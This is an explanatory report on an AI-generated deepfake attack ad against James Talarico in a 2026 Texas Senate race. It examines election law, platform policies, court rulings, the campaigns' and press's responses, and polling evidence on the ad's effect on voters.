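The approval statement dates from a 2002 campaign finance law. In a television ad, a candidate must appear on screen to say he or she approved the message, or say it over a clearly identifiable picture of himself or herself. The statement must also appear in writing for at least four seconds, in readable colors. Supporters hoped candidates would make fewer harsh attacks if they had to take responsibility for them in person. The rule does not require any mention of AI.

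A second federal law, on fraudulent misrepresentation, bars a candidate from pretending to speak or act for an opponent in a way that damages the opponent. A typical violation would be Paxton's campaign sending out a letter as if it came from Talarico's. In 2023 the advocacy group Public Citizen asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC) to make clear that the law covers deepfakes. Digital Watch's *Deepfakes in campaign ads expose limits of Texas election law* reports that the commission declined the following year to begin writing a formal rule on AI in political ads. It instead issued an interpretation stating that the ban applies regardless of the technology used.

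The interpretation probably did not help Talarico. The law is aimed at lies about who is behind a message, and Paxton appears at the end of "King James" to approve the message, so he was not passing off the ad as Talarico's own. One could argue that having an AI-generated Talarico deliver a speech amounts to pretending to speak for him, but an anonymous deepfake of Talarico withdrawing from the race would be a much clearer case.

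Broadcasters could not have kept the ad off television. Under the Communications Act of 1934, a station that sells time to a candidate cannot censor what the candidate broadcasts. In 1959 the Supreme Court ruled that people cannot sue a station for defamation over such an ad, because the station has no choice about its content. The protection covers ads that include the candidate's voice or picture, and Paxton's appearance at the end would have met that condition.

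Stations may reject ads from super PACs and other outside groups, and can be sued over their content. A Houston television station could therefore have refused the Citizens for Sanity ad in which a fake Talarico preaches in the street. The no-censorship rule, which exists so that station owners can't favor one candidate by silencing another, would have kept it from refusing Paxton's ad.

In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasters, proposed that stations announce when a political ad contains AI-generated content. The commission had not adopted the proposal by January 2025, when Brendan Carr, a commissioner who opposed it, became chairman.

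### Platform policies

The no-censorship rule does not cover websites, so X, YouTube and Meta could set their own conditions for "King James." Their policies generally relied on disclosure and let campaigns show fake versions of their opponents.

- **YouTube.** Google, which owns YouTube, began in November 2023 to require election advertisers to disclose realistic synthetic content. Advertisers tick a box when they set up a campaign, and for some formats Google then adds a label. YouTube also labels ordinary uploads. The Texas Tribune found the words "Altered or synthetic content" on a cartoonish video of Jasmine Crockett and Trump as babies.
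- **Meta.** Facebook and Instagram introduced a similar rule in January 2024. A political advertiser must disclose a realistic video that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do. Meta can reject an ad if the advertiser fails to disclose this.
- **X.** The platform has had a policy against manipulated media that may deceive people and lead to harm, with more room for satire. It can add labels, and its users can attach explanatory "community notes" to posts.

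These policies depend heavily on advertisers' honesty and on how readily the companies enforce them. In July 2024, X's owner, Elon Musk, shared a video with an AI-generated voice of Kamala Harris without saying it was a parody. Senator Amy Klobuchar said the post broke X's policy, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), an account by lawyers for the video's creator.

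X flagged some AI-generated material in the Texas race. The San Antonio Current's *James Talarico calls out Ken Paxton for data center plan* reported that X labeled a graphic Paxton had posted about data centers as probably made with AI. The NRSC's March video of Talarico received a community note explaining that it was a deepfake based on his real statements. According to the Dallas Express, "an experimental AI contributor" wrote the note. It is unclear whether X, YouTube or Meta put a label or note on "King James," and whether Paxton's campaign made the disclosures that YouTube and Meta required for paid ads.

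### The free-speech case and the case for regulation

The First Amendment gives political speech its strongest protection, including much speech that is false or unfair. Critics of deepfake laws argue that politicians will use these laws against mockery. FIRE, a free-speech group, warned in *Texas legislators file unconstitutional bills to prohibit use of AI* that a broad ban could let prosecutors investigate candidates they oppose. FIRE also thought that one of the Texas bills might make it a crime for someone like Representative Jennifer Wexton, who addressed the House in an AI-generated version of her voice after a disease weakened it, to use such a voice in a campaign ad. That seems unlikely, because the bill required intent to deceive and Wexton was not misleading anyone about who was speaking. The worry about prosecutors is more convincing, since they would have to decide what a political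 opponent intended.

FIRE also argued that Texas already has laws against fraud and defamation. But Talarico would have struggled to win a defamation case over "King James." A public figure must prove that the speaker made a false statement of fact and either knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Paxton could have argued that most of the lines were close to Talarico's own words and that the biblical setting was parody. The change from "six sexes" to "six genders" would have given Talarico a stronger claim, but the difference is small.

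The best argument for regulation is that a realistic fake can mislead people in ways an ordinary attack doesn't. Viewers who hear a narrator say that Talarico hates Christianity know the claim comes from an opponent, but if Talarico himself appears to say it, they may take it as proof. A label could correct that impression without changing the ad's argument. The San Antonio Current cited a survey by iProov in which fewer than 0.1% of people reliably identified the deepfakes they saw. iProov sells identity verification and so benefits from alarm about deepfakes, but even if the detection rate were much higher, many viewers would still be fooled.

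The two sides also disagree about whether candidates can counter a fake by answering it, a remedy courts usually prefer to a ban. Talarico could realistically do this because he had eight weeks, far more money than Paxton's campaign and plenty of press attention. A school board candidate who faced a deepfake on the last weekend before an election would have none of these. This is the best justification for a short window like the one in Texas, but such a window also makes the law least effective against fakes that circulate for months.

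### How courts have ruled

Texas's highest criminal court has not ruled on the deepfake offense, but it has struck down another part of the same section. John Stafford, a Democratic activist in Plano, faced prosecution under that provision for sending text messages that appeared to come from a Republican or conservative campaign. The provision made it a crime to misstate the source of a campaign message to influence an election. In September 2024, the court held 8–1 in *Ex Parte Stafford* (McClure, 2024) that it violated the First Amendment.

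The court applied strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show that it has a compelling reason to restrict speech and has chosen the least restrictive way to do it. The judges accepted that Texas had a compelling interest in honest elections, but the law also covered true statements, anonymous messages and parody. Keller (2024), concurring in *Ex Parte Stafford*, pointed out that satirists routinely attribute invented statements to politicians, and that a law limited to what people "assert as fact" might have avoided the problem.

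The deepfake offense is narrower, because it requires intent to deceive and covers only depictions of events that did not happen, so it would have a better chance of surviving a court challenge. But it shares the phrase about intent to "injure a candidate or influence the result of an election," which the court thought could cover almost any political speech. The court also accepted that truthful replies might not have been an adequate alternative to the law about sources.

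Federal courts have considered similar laws in Minnesota and California. Minnesota's covers the 90 days before an election and applies to fakes so realistic that a reasonable person would believe them. Christopher Kohls, who made the Harris video, and Mary Franson, a state legislator who shared Musk's post of it, sued to block the law. In February 2026 a federal appeals court refused to suspend it (The Volokh Conspiracy, *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law*, 2026). The judges reasoned that Kohls had labeled his video a parody, so it was not a deepfake under the law and he had no reason to fear being penalized. They found that Franson might have broken the law by sharing it without a label, but that she had waited 16 months to sue.

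Under that ruling, an AI label might not be enough to protect an ad like "King James." Kohls had labeled his video "PARODY," a warning not to take its statements as fact. An "AI generated" label discloses only how the footage was made, and viewers could still believe that it reproduced a real speech. The Texas law also depends on what the creator intended, whereas Minnesota's depends on what a reasonable viewer would believe.

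The court did not decide whether Minnesota's law is constitutional, and it later refused to rehear the case. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls and Franson, reported that their lawsuit was on hold for possible coordination with a separate lawsuit by X. A judge had denied X an early victory in December 2025 because the company had not shown that the law could harm it, according to Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison* (2025).

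California lost more decisively. Its law AB 2839 banned deceptive AI-generated election content in the 120 days before an election. It also required labels on satire and parody (Spoto, 2025, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*). *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025) defended the law. In August 2025, Judge Mendez ruled against the state in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). He acknowledged that deepfakes arguably threaten elections but wrote that California "cannot preemptively sterilize political content" (The Washington Times, 2025). He also ruled against a second law, AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove deceptive AI-generated election content, because it conflicted with a federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

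California appealed in September 2025. Both sides had filed briefs by March 2026, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*, and the challengers defended the ruling on AB 2655 in theirs. Rulings on Minnesota's and California's laws would not bind courts in Texas, which is in a different federal circuit, though Texas judges could find the reasoning persuasive.

### Complaints

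It is not publicly clear whether anyone filed a formal complaint about "King James." The San Antonio Current reported that Democrats had alerted the University of Texas that Patrick's football ad used its brand without written consent, and Axios mentioned a complaint in New York about a different AI-generated ad. People who file complaints with the FEC may announce them, but the FEC keeps complaints confidential until it closes a case, so one about Paxton's ad could have been pending without the public knowing.

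## How did Talarico, Paxton's supporters and the press respond?

Talarico had little prospect of forcing "King James" offline. His campaign had faced AI-generated attacks since March, when the NRSC released its "dramatic reading" of his old posts. By October, he was using the AI attacks in his own advertising as evidence that Paxton was dishonest. Paxton's supporters replied that the words were Talarico's own.

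### From brief statements to a television ad

The first replies from Talarico's campaign were about Republican motives. In March, his spokesman JT Ennis told Dale that the Republicans still competing for the nomination were "scared of James Talarico" and were making deepfakes "to mislead Texans." In a statement to the Washington Examiner, the campaign added that the "billionaires who prop them up" were scared too. Ennis did not address the posts individually or tell Dale which comments the NRSC had invented.

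Some Democrats were getting the same advice. The Bulwark's *How to Counter the GOP’s AI Psyops*, published that month, cited the psychologist Drew Westen, who recommends that candidates respond to emotional attacks by showing their character instead of fact-checking. Talarico had already done this when Senate Republicans circulated a genuine recording of him saying that Christ is "the immigrant deported without due process." He reposted it with the words "I approve this message," and his post did six times as well as theirs, according to The Bulwark.

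That reply works when a candidate is willing to defend what he said, but Talarico could hardly have approved the message of "King James," in which he appears to rewrite Genesis.

In June, Citizens for Sanity released an ad in which a fake Talarico sang about changing children's gender. *The Era of Deepfakes Is Giving Democrats Heartache* (Egan and Stein, 2026) describes the Talarico campaign's options. Condemning the ad or threatening to sue could cause a Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress something draws attention to it. Saying nothing, in the hope that voters would miss the ad or dismiss it, could let the claim spread unanswered. Citizens for Sanity had leaked that it was spending a six-figure sum on the ad, so it evidently wanted the publicity.

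Dale wrote that the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC) saw little downside to deepfakes, because outrage and news coverage brought more attention to the message. Weigel (2026) wrote in *As Republicans embrace AI in campaigning, Democrats bet on a backlash* that Democrats had largely stopped complaining about the committee's AI videos by April.

In August, the San Antonio Current reported that Talarico had criticized Paxton for a graphic about data centers, the large computing facilities AI depends on, after X flagged it. This let Talarico object to Paxton's use of AI without repeating an attack on himself.

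When "King James" appeared in September, Ennis told the San Antonio Current in a one-sentence response that Paxton and his "billionaire backers" were using deepfakes to "literally put words in James' mouth because they can't rely on facts." The charge of putting words in his mouth is fair, since the AI-generated Talarico speaks at least one line that Talarico never said in that form, but the claim about facts is too broad because other lines are close to genuine quotations. Ennis also blurred the ad's origin by mentioning Paxton's backers, since it came from Paxton's own campaign.

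The Advocate, an LGBTQ magazine, also asked Talarico's campaign for comment and got no answer. The campaign may have been trying not to prolong the story, or it may have missed the request.

Talarico was meanwhile trying to get Paxton to debate him. In a fundraising post on September 29, *Ken Paxton said the quiet part out loud* (2026), he complained that Paxton's campaign had committed to debates in July and then stopped answering the Texas news organizations organizing them. He wrote that Fox News had agreed that day to host one, and that Paxton's campaign was not responding to that offer either. He accused Paxton of letting wealthy donors "do the talking on his behalf." A debate would have let Talarico explain the remarks quoted in the ad with Paxton present.

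Talarico responded most directly around October 1, in an ad in which he walks among television sets playing the attacks on him. Raw America (2026), a partisan Substack account that praised the ad, quoted its main line, in which Talarico says he doesn't have to use AI "because the truth about Ken Paxton is bad enough."

The risk of spreading the attacks was probably smaller by then than in June, because many Texans had already seen ads against Talarico after weeks of heavy spending. Showing those ads on a row of screens let him acknowledge them without using his airtime to discuss Hebrew nouns or chromosomes. It also brought the subject back to corruption, the issue he had wanted to fight the election on since May. Viewers who accepted that Paxton had faked his opponent's speech had one more reason to distrust Paxton.

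Talarico's reply didn't make clear which of the remarks were really his, so someone who heard only the reply might conclude that Paxton's campaign had invented them all. He did not claim that himself, and he defended "God is nonbinary" at a town hall the same month.

Some conservatives may have seen the ad as a sign of weakness. *This Ad Is How You Know That Talarico Is in Trouble* (Chalfant, 2026), published in Townhall on October 2, is probably about it. The inference is reasonable because candidates who are comfortably ahead often avoid repeating attacks, but a candidate with plenty of money may also answer attacks as a precaution.

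On October 12, Talarico (2026) posted another ad with a note in parentheses: "This ad was made by humans — not AI." The ad accused data center companies of funding Paxton and getting tax breaks while ordinary Texans paid the bill. The note promoted the absence of AI, whereas AI labels usually disclose its use. It also suited the ad's subject, because viewers who resented data centers might resent AI-generated ads for the same reason.

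### What Democrats hoped to gain

Talarico was following a strategy that other Democrats had adopted, partly by choice and partly because their supporters left them few alternatives. Weigel wrote that the party was siding with voters who feared AI, leaving AI imagery to Republicans and "waiting for the backlash." Many Democrats worried that artists and camera crews would lose work. A candidate who had criticized data centers would also look hypocritical for using AI, even to clean up a photograph. Months later, Shuham's headline about "King James" described Democrats as betting that the ad would backfire.

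Vikki Goodwin, the Democrat running against Dan Patrick, had responded to a deepfake of her much as Talarico would, by asking voters to judge her opponent's honesty by his ads. She told the San Antonio Current in September that her platform resonated with people, "so I don't really need to lie," and that she saw no need for negative AI ads of her own.

Republican strategists thought Democrats were giving up a useful tool for no benefit. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist and AI enthusiast, told Weigel, "There's no prize for running an artisanal campaign." Joanna Rodriguez, the NRSC's communications director, said AI could save thousands of dollars and days of work. Weigel also noted that "slop," a common insult for careless AI-generated material, angered progressives but not conservatives. Republicans could therefore use AI with little risk of angering their own base.

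Julian Mulvey, who made ads for Democrats, also disagreed with his party's caution about AI because he thought the technology offered too many visual possibilities to ignore. But he approved of rules against putting words in an opponent's mouth. He cited California as a place with such rules, although a federal judge had already ruled against the state's main ban on election deepfakes. Mulvey could therefore have objected to "King James" and still found Talarico's "made by humans" note pointless.

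The contrast between the parties was also less clear than Talarico's slogan suggested. Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, had posted an AI video of Trump and senior officials crying in handcuffs, and Jasmine Crockett had apparently used AI in the Texas primary. Talarico could speak for his own ads, but Republicans could fairly answer that other Democrats used AI too.

### "He's said all of those things"

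The best-known defense of "King James" came from the Blaze host Pat Gray. Blaze Media reported that Gray predicted critics would "scream" about the use of AI and said the lines were "all things that James Talarico has actually said," but "just not right after each other."

The NRSC made a more careful version of this argument in March, when it defended its ad as a way to visualize Talarico's real posts. Rodriguez said Democrats were "panicking after hearing James Talarico's own words."

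A serious argument supports these remarks. Campaigns have always quoted their opponents, and people don't generally object when a narrator reads a quotation aloud or an editor prints it on screen. Few voters will look up a five-year-old legislative debate or listen to a long podcast about theology. If a lifelike figure gets them to notice what a candidate said, they learn something true and relevant to their vote. On this view, an ad's honesty depends on its words, and the AI-generated speaker is only a way of presenting them.

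AI is particularly useful when no recording exists. Weigel cites Chuck Schumer, who told a news outlet during a government shutdown that "every day gets better for us." He did not say it on camera, so the NRSC used AI to generate video of him saying it. There was also no recording of Talarico saying what he had written in his old posts. Fortune (2026) reported that Chris LaCivita, a Republican consultant working for a group that supported Cornyn, had called one of the posts "great ad copy" days before the NRSC released its video.

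Paxton's defenders could add that he hid nothing about his own role, since he appeared on screen to approve the ad. They could also point to its obvious jokes. *How Political Ads Became More Bizarre Than Ever* (Rahmanan, 2026) describes the ad as showing Talarico at a desk, illustrating his revised Bible with a portrait of himself in a crown, which few people would think he had really done.

Gray's defense is strongest for the lines about hating Christianity and about America not being a Christian nation, which are among the closest to Talarico's own words. The line "God was nonbinary" is close enough that most listeners would accept it as his.

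Gray was wrong to say "all," though, because the campaign altered the line about six genders. He also gave no date or recording for the phrase "radical feminist" or for the line about worship.

The NRSC's argument about visualizing real words also fits "King James" less well than it fits the March ad. The March ad drew on posts that existed only as text, whereas Paxton's campaign could have played recordings of most of the remarks behind "King James."

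At least one other group used Talarico's own words in an ad with similar material. The Washington Examiner's *GOP torches James Talarico in new ad* describes a compilation of his past posts and clips of him speaking, made by Win It Back PAC, a conservative super PAC. After he says that there are six biological sexes, the ad attributes the line to "the woke James bible." The pun is nearly the same as Paxton's, but viewers hear Talarico's actual claim first. The group still misstated his view by accusing him of fighting for "6 genders," even though it used a real quotation.

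Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, who had been fairly positive about the NRSC's label in March, thought Paxton made a tactical mistake. She told Axios that he would "probably be better served just letting the quotes speak for themselves," because AI made the attack murky and linked him to a technology that people on both the left and the right distrusted.

Paxton has not publicly explained why he used AI. His campaign did not answer when The Advocate asked why it had not used real video, the hardest question for the ad's defenders. Axios and the San Antonio Current quoted no explanation from him either. Gray was speaking for himself, and the NRSC's supporters were talking about a different ad six months earlier. Paxton might have justified "King James" on other grounds, such as satire.

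### Altered words, lost context and an invented performance

The Advocate made the fullest case against the ad, accusing Paxton's campaign of taking fragments of real remarks out of context, changing some of the wording and combining them into a speech Talarico never gave. Some of these objections would also apply to an ad made without AI.

The objection to altered wording is the easiest to prove, but it applies mainly to the lines about six genders and a "radical feminist," so a critic who relied on it alone would leave much of the ad unchallenged.

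The objection about missing context is stronger for the line about hating Christianity than for "America is not a Christian nation." Talarico followed the first line with his reasons for staying, but the reasoning omitted from the second supports the same conclusion.

This objection also applies to ads that don't use AI. In May, PolitiFact (2026) found that another Paxton ad had left out part of Talarico's remarks about a "giant welcome mat" at the border. The NRSC's March ad similarly left out the context of Talarico's post about "radicalized white men", which he wrote while lamenting mass shootings of Black, Hispanic and Asian Americans, according to Fortune. A printed quotation would have left out that context too, but the ad also showed a fake Talarico reading the post with a smile.

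Gray defended the ad's sentences, but that defense cannot rebut the objection that the performance was invented, because the accusation that Talarico puts himself above scripture comes from the performance.

A defender could reply that the scene is plainly a joke, which is probably true of the crayon and the crown. But that is hard to reconcile with Gray's reply, because viewers who are supposed to treat the ad as parody have no reason to believe the lines are authentic. If they are supposed to believe the lines, the realistic face and voice matter, because people normally rely on these to judge whether someone said something.

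Julie Johnson, a Democratic congresswoman from Texas, suggested a useful test when she discussed AI ads in her own primary with Weigel. She had sponsored a bill to let candidates sue over "materially deceptive" AI ads. She did not object much to AI versions of her own face, but she did object to a fake image of her with Trump and Kristi Noem, who had served in his cabinet, "because that's just never happened." By that standard, an ad showing an AI-generated Talarico rewriting Genesis would fail. An ad in which he repeated his exact remark about hating Christianity might be tolerable, though Johnson might still want the rest of his answer included.

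Critics overstated their case too. The Advocate opened its article by saying that the campaign had found Talarico's real words insufficient and "manufactured new ones," though it later explained where several of the lines came from. The opening did not mention that Talarico really had called God nonbinary.

### How outlets described the ad

News organizations had to fit a mixture of quotation, alteration and invention into a headline or an opening sentence, and most emphasized one ingredient:

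| Outlet or writer | Description | How accurate it is |
|---|---|---|
| San Antonio Current | Talarico "reads fake bible passages" | Right about the mock scripture; leaves out the two lines in ordinary speech and the real remarks behind the script |
| The Advocate | "literally fake"; a "deepfake" | Right about the footage; too broad if readers apply it to every line |
| Blaze Media | "James Talarico's own words" | Right about some lines; wrong about the six genders |
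| Gore | "AI-Heavy Ad Leaves Out Context" | Right, but the headline omits the altered wording |
| Axios | Real remarks, some altered, sometimes without context | The most complete short description |
| Rahmanan | A "fabricated scene" | Right about the performance; does not settle whether the words are real |

"Deepfake" is accurate because the video is realistic and Talarico never gave the performance. The term would apply even if every word were quoted perfectly, since it describes how the footage misrepresents an event. But many readers probably take it to mean that the statements are false too. The phrase "own words" can mislead readers into thinking that Talarico delivered the lines as shown.

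Blaze Media credited Paxton in its headline with using Talarico's own words, but reported in the article that the AI-generated Talarico reads "a fictional monologue." The conservative writer Giatti also emphasized authenticity in a headline about "Talarico's Own Claims." The Advocate led with the fabrication and explained the genuine remarks further down. Conservative and progressive readers who saw only the headlines would have gotten nearly opposite impressions of the video.

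The Advocate's phrase "anti-trans attack" is a defensible interpretation. The script does not mention transgender people, but "nonbinary" and "six genders" come from Talarico's arguments against a bill restricting transgender students in school sports. But the phrase understates religion, which most of the lines are about.

Gore was right to focus on context, because several statements sound worse without it. But "missing context" is too mild for the ad as a whole. Fact-checkers commonly use the phrase for real clips cut too short, and restoring the rest of Talarico's remarks would not make the Bible scene real.

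Other journalists were more interested in the ad as part of a trend. Asch (2026) wrote in the full headline of *Ken Paxton put out an AI-generated attack ad* that Paxton was "not the only one." Rahmanan compared the ad to an internet meme and thought its exaggeration was the entertainment. That explains why people might share it, but treating it mainly as entertainment makes it easy to overlook that some of the accusations were close to the truth.

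In June, Axios had written of the NRSC's ad, "The posts were real. Talarico reading them was not." "King James" could not be described so simply, because an accurate account had to separate the words from the performance and then identify which words were real.

Journalists also faced a version of Talarico's June dilemma, because it was hard to explain the ad without showing it to more people. The Advocate embedded the full video below its article and invited readers to watch "the fake AI-generated ad."

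## Did the ad affect voters?

No published poll, focus group or ad test appears to have measured the effect of "King James". Paxton's campaign may have tested it privately, as campaigns often do before paying to run an ad. The public evidence is indirect and comes from general polls of the race, the election result, surveys about AI in politics and experiments with other fake videos.

A direct test would be easy to design. Researchers would randomly assign some voters to watch "King James" and others to watch an unrelated ad, then ask everyone how they planned to vote. With random assignment, a large enough difference between the groups could be attributed to the ad. A third group could watch the original recordings of Talarico, which would show whether AI made the attack more effective.

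Most political ads change few votes, so a test of "King James" would need a very large sample. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 ads from the 2016 presidential campaign on about 34,000 people and found that the ads shifted vote choice by less than one percentage point on average. Even if "King James" moved two voters in every hundred, a simple test would need nearly 10,000 people in each group to detect that reliably.

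### Polls before and after the ad

Talarico's lead in the polls did not shrink after the ad came out. Polls by the same organization are the fairest to compare, because pollsters differ in how they find respondents and whom they count as voters.

| Pollster | Dates | Sample | Talarico | Paxton | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Univision/YouGov | August 27–September 4 | 1,000 registered voters | 48% | 43% | ±3.6 |
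| Univision/YouGov | October 13–21 | 1,000 registered voters | 50% | 45% | ±3.8 |
| University of Texas | August 5–13 | 1,200 registered voters | 42% | 39% | ±2.8 |
| University of Texas | September 25–October 5 | 861 likely voters | 50% | 47% | ±3.3 |
| Emerson College | August 9–10 | 1,000 likely voters | 46% | 47% | ±3.0 |
| Emerson College | September 12–14 | 1,000 likely voters | 47% | 46% | ±3.0 |
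| Siena University and partners | July 27–30 | 619 likely voters | 47% | 43% | ±4.7 |
| Siena University and partners | September 8–11 | 614 likely voters | 49% | 43% | ±4.3 |

Talarico's lead stayed at five points in the Univision polls and three in the University of Texas polls, and it grew by two points in the other two pairs of polls. But these polls could easily have missed a real effect in either direction. A poll's stated margin of error applies to each candidate's share. The margin of error for the lead is nearly twice as large, and for a change in the lead between two polls it is larger still. In the Univision polls, the lead would have had to change by about ten points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

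The University of Texas polls are also hard to compare. The August poll covered registered voters, 14% of whom were undecided, while the later poll covered likely voters and reported no undecided voters. Both candidates gained eight points between the polls, mostly because of how the pollster handled undecided voters.

The final polls also underestimated Talarico's margin by about nine points. On average, they showed him ahead by about three points, and he won by twelve. The trends in the polls could still be useful if the error was the same before and after the ad, but it was several times larger than the likely effect of any single ad.

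Even if the polls had clearly changed, they would not have shown whether the ad was the cause, because it came out just before the Republican convention in Dallas and at the start of weeks of heavy advertising, including Talarico's ads responding to the AI attacks.

A poll comparing the votes of people who had seen "King James" with the votes of people who hadn't would not have shown whether the ad changed anyone's vote. People who watch political videos online differ from those who don't, and a Republican who follows Paxton on X would be likely both to see the ad and to vote for him. To separate the ad's effect from its viewers' existing views, researchers would need to randomly assign who saw it, or find two similar areas where, by chance, it was shown in only one.

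### The result

Talarico won by about 55% to 43%. KVIA's *Talarico’s early vote alone surpassed Paxton’s total in Texas Senate race* (2026) reported the Texas secretary of state's figures from two days after the election, when Talarico's 4,397,474 early votes exceeded Paxton's total of 4,249,373. An updated count gave Talarico 5,447,080 votes and Paxton 4,250,704, a difference of 12.1 percentage points.

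Some early reports gave a different figure. On election night, Radcliffe (2026) wrote in *James Talarico beats Ken Paxton in Texas Democratic breakthrough* that Talarico had 60% of the vote. That was probably a partial count, because she published the article at about 10 p.m. in Texas. DeGuzman (2026) explains in *Here’s how Texas elections get certified, making results official* that Texas results become official only when state and local officials certify them weeks later. The updated count differed from the November 5 figures by only a few thousand votes.

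The election result doesn't show whether the ad failed or even helped Talarico, because nobody can observe how people would have voted without it. Without the ad, he might have won by 11 points or by 13.

An effect of that size would matter in a closer race. If 1% of voters had switched from one candidate to the other, the margin would have changed by about 200,000 votes. Cobler noted that Beto O'Rourke lost his 2018 Senate race by roughly 220,000. Talarico won by almost 1.2 million, so the ad could have moved many votes in either direction without changing the winner.

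Other races suggest that much of Talarico's margin had little to do with him or Paxton. Democrats won every statewide office on the ballot. Gina Hinojosa beat Governor Greg Abbott by about seven points, Vikki Goodwin beat Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick by about six, and Nathan Johnson won Paxton's open seat as attorney general by a similar margin. Democratic candidates for the US House together beat Republicans by almost six points statewide.

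The Senate margin was therefore about five points wider than the margin in the governor's race and six points wider than in the others. Something about the two candidates or their campaigns probably explains that gap. The ad may have contributed, but so may Paxton's impeachment, the accusation of adultery, and Talarico's fundraising and appeal as a candidate. Hinojosa and Goodwin also faced an AI-generated attack, in Patrick's football ad, so their races don't show what happens without one.

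Radcliffe did not mention the ad among her explanations. She pointed to Paxton's scandals, the growth of the suburbs, and anger at immigration enforcement, which Democrats said had mobilized Hispanic voters. She also thought Talarico's ability to present faith as a Democratic strength was central to his success. If she was right, Paxton's attack on Talarico's religion did not stop that appeal from working.

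### How religious voters split

CNN's exit poll offers a limited test of that idea. White evangelicals made up 20% of voters and supported Paxton by 80% to 17%. Everyone else supported Talarico by 65% to 33%.

Paxton did worse with white evangelicals than Trump, who won almost 90% of their votes in 2024. But the decline seems to have happened before "King James" came out. In late July, a Fox News poll had Paxton at 78% among white evangelicals, almost the same as his share in November. The comparison is rough, but there is no sign that the ad brought many of these voters back to Paxton or drove many more away.

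If the exit poll is accurate, Paxton would have lost by nearly six points even if every white evangelical voter had chosen him. He needed many more votes from other groups, including Catholics, mainline Protestants and people with no religion. Some of those voters may have found the ad persuasive and others offensive, but the split between white evangelicals and everyone else does not separate these two groups.

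Opinions of Trump divided voters more sharply than religion did. Paxton won 93% of those who approved of Trump's performance, and Talarico won 89% of those who disapproved. Overall, 59% disapproved and 40% approved. An exit poll can't prove that Trump's unpopularity decided the race, because people who have already chosen a party tend to judge the president along party lines. But when voters are this divided, there are fewer of them for any single ad to persuade.

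### Most voters condemn videos like this

Voters say they strongly disapprove of ads like this. The AAPC Foundation, which is linked to the American Association of Political Consultants, surveyed 1,568 likely voters about uses of AI in campaigns. About nine in ten said it was completely unacceptable to fabricate a video of an opponent saying something, even if the video was labeled.

The question fits "King James" fairly well, but not perfectly. Talarico had said something close to most of the ad's lines, and respondents might have been more tolerant of a fake video that repeated real remarks. They might also have judged an obvious parody less harshly.

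Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026) reports a May survey of 1,000 people that included a more direct question about votes. Of those surveyed, 44.7% said that learning a campaign had used AI for materials such as websites, ads and canvassing scripts would make them less likely to support the candidate, including 23.8% who said much less likely. Almost three-quarters wanted campaigns always to disclose when they use AI to write or generate a message.

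These answers are good evidence of what people think campaigns should do, but weak evidence of how they vote. The questions named no candidate, so respondents could condemn the practice without turning against someone they supported. A Republican who sees "King James" has to weigh that disapproval against their views on abortion, taxes, immigration and control of the Senate. Many people who say they would be less likely to support the sponsor would not have voted for that candidate anyway.

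If Texas voters held the same views as the likely voters in the AAPC Foundation's survey, about 90% of them considered such a video completely unacceptable. Yet 43% voted for Paxton, so at least a third of Texas voters would have rejected the practice and still supported the candidate who used it. Many of them probably never saw the ad or did not know that AI had generated the figure in it, but others presumably knew and had more important reasons for their choice.

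People who disapprove of the ad could also still be persuaded by it. For example, someone could think that Paxton should not have made it and still come away believing that Talarico hates Christianity.

Political consultants are more permissive than voters, although they answered a different question. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) cites a survey in which 68% of Republican consultants and 56% of Democratic consultants thought it ethical to make an entire ad with AI if the campaign disclosed it. Only 20% of the Republicans thought so without disclosure. An ad can be made with AI without faking an opponent's words, so consultants who approved of disclosed AI ads might still have objected to "King James."

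### Would voters punish Paxton for using AI?

Sarah Kreps of Cornell, who had called Paxton's use of AI an unnecessary risk, thought the ad might affect voters. She told Axios that people wanted "authenticity, not AI-generated slop."

Polling shows that more voters view AI negatively than positively, though the gap is smaller among Republicans. In a May survey by Siena University and the New York Times, 35% of registered voters called AI mostly bad and 16% called it mostly good, according to FiftyPlusOne. Among Republicans, 27% called it mostly bad and 22% mostly good. Paxton's supporters were therefore less likely than Talarico's to object to the technology.

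An AAPC Foundation experiment tested how people respond to AI labels, using two versions of an ad for a fictional mayoral election, one with AI-generated content and one without. The candidate in the ad promoted himself and contrasted himself with his opponent, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*. FiftyPlusOne reported that viewers paid closer attention to videos with noticeable AI labels but trusted the content less and were less receptive to the message.

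That hurts the sponsor but does not necessarily lose votes, since a viewer may dismiss the message and think no worse of the candidate. The fictional ad resembled an ordinary local campaign spot and did not attribute invented statements to the opponent. The result applies to "King James" only if viewers noticed a label, which is uncertain because the reports on the ad did not describe one.

FiftyPlusOne also suggested that an AI-generated ad could make voters doubt the same accusation when a more credible ad repeats it later. That would have made the ad a serious mistake for Paxton, because other Republican groups were attacking Talarico's views with genuine clips. A backlash could plausibly spread this way, but the experiment did not test it.

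Experiments on whether people punish the sponsor have produced mixed results:

- **Fictional candidates.** Scott Babwah Brennen and colleagues at New York University tested AI labels on ads for invented candidates in 2024. Labels made people think less of the candidate who had made an attack ad, and did not clearly change their opinion of the candidate it attacked.
- **Real parties.** In a survey and two experiments with a total of 7,635 Americans, people objected more to deceptive uses of AI than to other campaign uses. But learning about deception did not substantially lower their opinion of the party responsible. It increased support for strict regulation of AI, including a ban on developing it.

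The difference makes sense because people know nothing about a fictional candidate except what the experiment tells them, so a label can affect their whole impression. They already have strong feelings about the Republican and Democratic parties, so one more fact changes little. Voters' views of Paxton were more like their views of the parties. Texans had heard about his scandals for years, and most who still supported him had accepted worse things than an AI-generated ad.

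Kreps was probably right that AI made the attack less credible to some viewers, but there is little evidence that using AI lost Paxton many votes. If people are mostly angry at AI itself, candidates also have little electoral reason to stop making such ads.

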